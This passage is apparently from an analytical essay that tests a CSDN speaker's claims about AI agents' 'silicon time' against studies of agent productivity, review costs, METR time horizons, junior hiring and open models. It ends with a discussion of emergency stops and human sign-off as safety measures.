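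The 80% comes from a study Jiang cites of staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person's input. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports this figure. Jiang concludes that the agents are fast enough, but people can't assign tasks and check results quickly enough to keep them busy. Wilmers and colleagues also call human attention the bottleneck.

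Jiang's figures match the study, but they don't all measure the same thing. He also cites March 2026 as the month when agents' hours first passed those of employees. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, that comparison includes agents running on their own, while the six-to-one ratio covers only agents that employees were directing. Taking 80% off the ratio would not give the real work done, because the ratio already leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes, as 박정환 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. The ratio is also based on a 40-hour week for every employee, so it is too high if they work longer.

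Idle agents are also much less of a problem than idle employees, because an agent waiting for an answer generates no tokens to pay for. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

### The cost of checking

Jiang's formula leaves out quality. It counts an hour of agent work as equal to an hour of human work, so it could undervalue or overvalue what the agent produces. Jiang mentions a two-week project for which AI finished a first version in thirty minutes. The formula would count that as half an hour of output whether the version saved somebody days of work or turned out to be useless.

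Anthropic's figures suggest that agents' code isn't generally worse than people's. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that the same person had written by hand and with agents, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates over the following 90 days, although bad code can survive that long if nobody notices the problem. The study also includes a warning, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), that more code does not necessarily mean better code.

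The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work. Suppose each agent hour in the earlier example needs 15 minutes of human checking. The 40 agent hours would then need 10 hours of checking, which is more than the programmer's 8-hour day. Doing nothing else, the programmer could check only 32 agent hours in a day, so output would be 32 hours, not 48. At Jiang's prices, the 40 agent hours would cost between 40 and 400 yuan, and the 10 hours of checking would cost 1,250 yuan.

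The fifteen-minute figure is invented, but there is certainly a lot to check. Hochstein calculates that a member of Anthropic's engineering and research staff, reading at 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a week, and a week has only 168 hours. Engineers must therefore leave most of it unread and rely on automated tests, samples or other agents.

Jiang argues that people will earn their money by checking work. In his view, the price of a standard product falls in proportion to how many copies of the work agents can do in parallel, so whatever can't be done in parallel becomes the expensive part. Programmers are no longer paid extra for being able to write code, only for rejecting it, which means knowing what not to build and whether a program can be trusted. Scientists can get many answers at once but still have to run experiments one after another.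 Financial analysts can no longer charge for reading quickly, but they can charge for going to a factory and counting the lorries at its gate.

His best example is Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Torvalds had dismissed AI as 90% marketing, but two years later, in October 2026, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for eight patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Four hours after he submitted them, a reviewer found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order. The AI's own tests had missed it. Jiang concluded that even Torvalds can't skip strict checking.

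In *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, Rudra (2026) confirms that the eight patches credit Claude Code and says they cut the kernel's extra work when many threads read the same file. CSDN's article is the only source for the race condition. This detail is believable because a program with such a fault works nearly every time it runs, so ordinary tests often miss it.

### AtomCode and DevOrder

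Jiang cites AtomCode as evidence that one person can direct a team of agents. A CSDN executive built this programming agent in 28 days as a rival to Claude Code. AI wrote all 40,000 lines, while the executive only set the direction and reviewed and rejected code. CSDN released AtomCode as open-source software on 18 April 2026. According to the conference article, it had 49 outside contributors and 367,000 downloads after 11 weeks, and now processes nearly 200 billion tokens a day.

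These are CSDN's figures for its own product. They suggest that one experienced person can produce a working program of this size very quickly, but they don't show how good the program is. The article reports no test comparing AtomCode with Claude Code, and the number of downloads doesn't show how many people kept using AtomCode.

Jiang's account of the reviewing is also hard to take literally, because the project recorded 1,146 commits (saved sets of changes), or 41 a day. In an eight-hour day, the executive would have had less than twelve minutes for each, including time to decide what the agent should do next. The executive may have worked very long days, or read only the important changes and trusted tests for the rest.

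DevOrder, the marketplace that CSDN launched at the conference, applies the same idea to paid work. A customer posts an order specifying what the result must do to pass. AI divides the order into tasks, the platform matches these with developers, and the developer receives the customer's money only after the result passes. On CSDN's old forum, members offered points for help and decided afterwards which answer deserved them. DevOrder's customers have to set their criteria before they see any work, which is harder but protects developers from customers who change the requirements later.

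The first orders cover training data, robotics, software for AI chips and engineers who install AI systems at a customer's company. DevOrder was too new in October to have results, so Jiang gave figures from a community of one-person companies in Wuhan. The community had more than 80 registered companies and more than 30 active founders, who had received projects worth 3 million yuan. Customers had accepted work worth just over 1 million yuan, or roughly 33,000 yuan for each of 30 founders, before costs. The article doesn't say how long this took, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could live on it.

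### Can AI do a day's work?

In Changsha, Jiang said that AI couldn't yet take over a whole job but could already do a working day's worth of tasks. The article supports this with figures from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. In those figures, the length of software task that AI has an even chance of completing rose from 4 seconds in 2019 to an hour in 2024, five hours in November 2025 and 17 hours in spring 2026.

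METR calls this measure the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. An agent with a 17-hour horizon therefore has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 17 hours, though it may finish much sooner.

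The figures are mostly right. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the longest measured horizon in January 2026. An hour for 2024 is slightly high, because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put leading models at around 50 minutes in March 2025. The 17 hours probably refers to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned the same day that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

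A more serious problem is that METR measures this "working day" with self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and results a computer can score. The people it times are new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. METR explicitly says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work, which depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project.

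The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work, because it uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, meaning its work was at least as good as a human professional's on about two projects in five. The best agent had scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. So Jiang's claim holds for well-defined software tasks, if a 50% chance of success is enough. It was still too strong for freelance work in general in November, but it may soon hold there too if scores keep rising at this rate.

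### Jobs after 2026

Jiang told his Changsha audience that silicon time was "not a round of layoffs" but a clearing of new land. He reasons that much useful work never gets done because hiring someone to do it costs too much. A product that once needed a market large enough to support a team can now survive on one that supports a single person and some agents.

This may well be true, but the rest of his advice points to smaller companies. He says a company needs at least two people, one who knows the business and is accountable for results, and one who divides up the work and sets limits for any number of agents. He told executives that adding a line for tokens to the budget was more useful than adding ten people. He thinks companies can do without managers who only pass on messages, while those who make decisions, train people and take responsibility become more valuable. The new one-person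 companies would have to absorb everyone the existing companies no longer need, and he doesn't estimate whether they could.

So far he is right about layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs, but it also found that companies were hiring fewer people. The drop in hiring hurts beginners most. 虎嗅网 reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 is nearly 20% below its 2022 peak. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, even though the company tripled in size within a year and kept adding technical staff.

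This trend is awkward for Jiang's argument, because the judgement he expects companies to pay for usually comes from years of junior work. Hochstein argues more generally that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Jiang does say that the basics are still valuable, including concurrency, which a reviewer must understand to spot a race condition. CSDN's response is a three-to-six-week internship that teaches beginners to direct AI. By CSDN's count, the first group of five interns delivered more than 20 projects for companies. That is encouraging, but the group is far too small to replace the entry-level jobs.

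### Shared models, private judgement

Jiang expects AI models to become a common resource, like electricity, that gives no company an advantage over its rivals. He says, "Models are shared, judgement is private." His example is Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers. He says Harvey is worth $15.5 billion even though it builds on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He attributes the value to clients' documents, the 25,000 agents and workflows the clients have built, the lawyers' standards for a good answer, and the corrections they feed back into the system.

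He multiplies these four factors together, so a company that lacks any one of them scores zero. The formula can't be calculated, since standards can't be measured in units. Its practical implication is more useful, which is that a company should write down each decision, the reason for it and the options it rejected, in plain text files that any model can read. The company then keeps its records if it changes supplier or a foreign supplier cuts it off. Winner Medical, a Chinese maker of medical supplies, has put thirty years of its founder's internal speeches into an agent, and employees can ask it what he would do.

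This advice conflicts with DevOrder. *具身同行，智构未来* (2026), a promotional report on the conference's opening day, says that the acceptance standards and tests from each order become part of the developer's own assets, ready for the next customer. But Jiang tells companies that their standards are the thing competitors can't copy. A customer who believed him would be unlikely to let a freelancer reuse them elsewhere, and neither article explains who owns the standards and tests.

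Jiang's case for open models is thus commercial, because they are cheap and a company can replace one with another. He also sees an opening for China's developers. Yiwu, a city famous for its wholesale market, remade the world's small goods with cheap labour, and Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei district remade its electronics with plentiful engineers. He argues that the next step is to remake the world's paid software and online services with silicon time. He cites an estimate from the investment firm Sequoia that agents could take on work worth $10 trillion, compared with $650 billion for all software sold by subscription.

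The comparison with Yiwu is weak in one respect, because labour there was cheaper than in the countries that bought the goods, while a developer in Bangalore or Berlin can rent agents too. And by Jiang's rule about prices, software that agents can easily copy will soon sell for almost nothing. He partly answers this by proposing that developers sell "flexible software", a stable core that agents keep adapting to each customer, so that the customer pays for a continuing service. Developers elsewhere could do the same, so China's advantage would have to come from something else, such as Shenzhen's hardware suppliers, which he also wants developers to use.

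### Emergency stops and signatures

Jiang's firmest statement about safety concerns a one-person factory with a computer-controlled machine tool. He would let AI design parts, write the machine's programs, diagnose faults and plan the work. But he would leave the emergency stop, movement limits and safety interlocks to a programmable logic controller, a simple industrial computer that repeatedly runs the same fixed checks. He said that "stop immediately when something goes wrong" must not depend on a probabilistic system. A language model can respond differently to the same situation, which is tolerable in a design tool but not in an emergency stop.

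This is sound engineering, and it works because the dangers of a machine tool are easy to define in advance. A sensor can detect whether a door is open or a cutter has moved too far. A fixed check is much harder to write for an agent that misreads a contract or gives a customer false information.

Jiang relies on people for that kind of work. Before a company starts an AI project, he wants it to write three short documents describing how the process runs, what a correct result looks like, and who reviews the work, signs for it and reverses it if it goes wrong. If the company can't write them clearly, he says, it shouldn't start. He also warned executives to be suspicious of any demonstration that runs perfectly.

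A signature shows who is responsible, and people probably check more carefully when their name is on the result. But someone whose agents produce work that would take 424 hours a week to read will not have seen most of what they sign for. Jiang's rule would protect customers better if it also limited how much work one person could sign for, which would limit the parallel coefficient.

Neither the 2019 transcript nor the article on the Changsha talks mentions catastrophic risks from AI or government regulation of it. This doesn't show what Jiang thinks about those subjects, since he was speaking to people who wanted to know how to use AI in their work.
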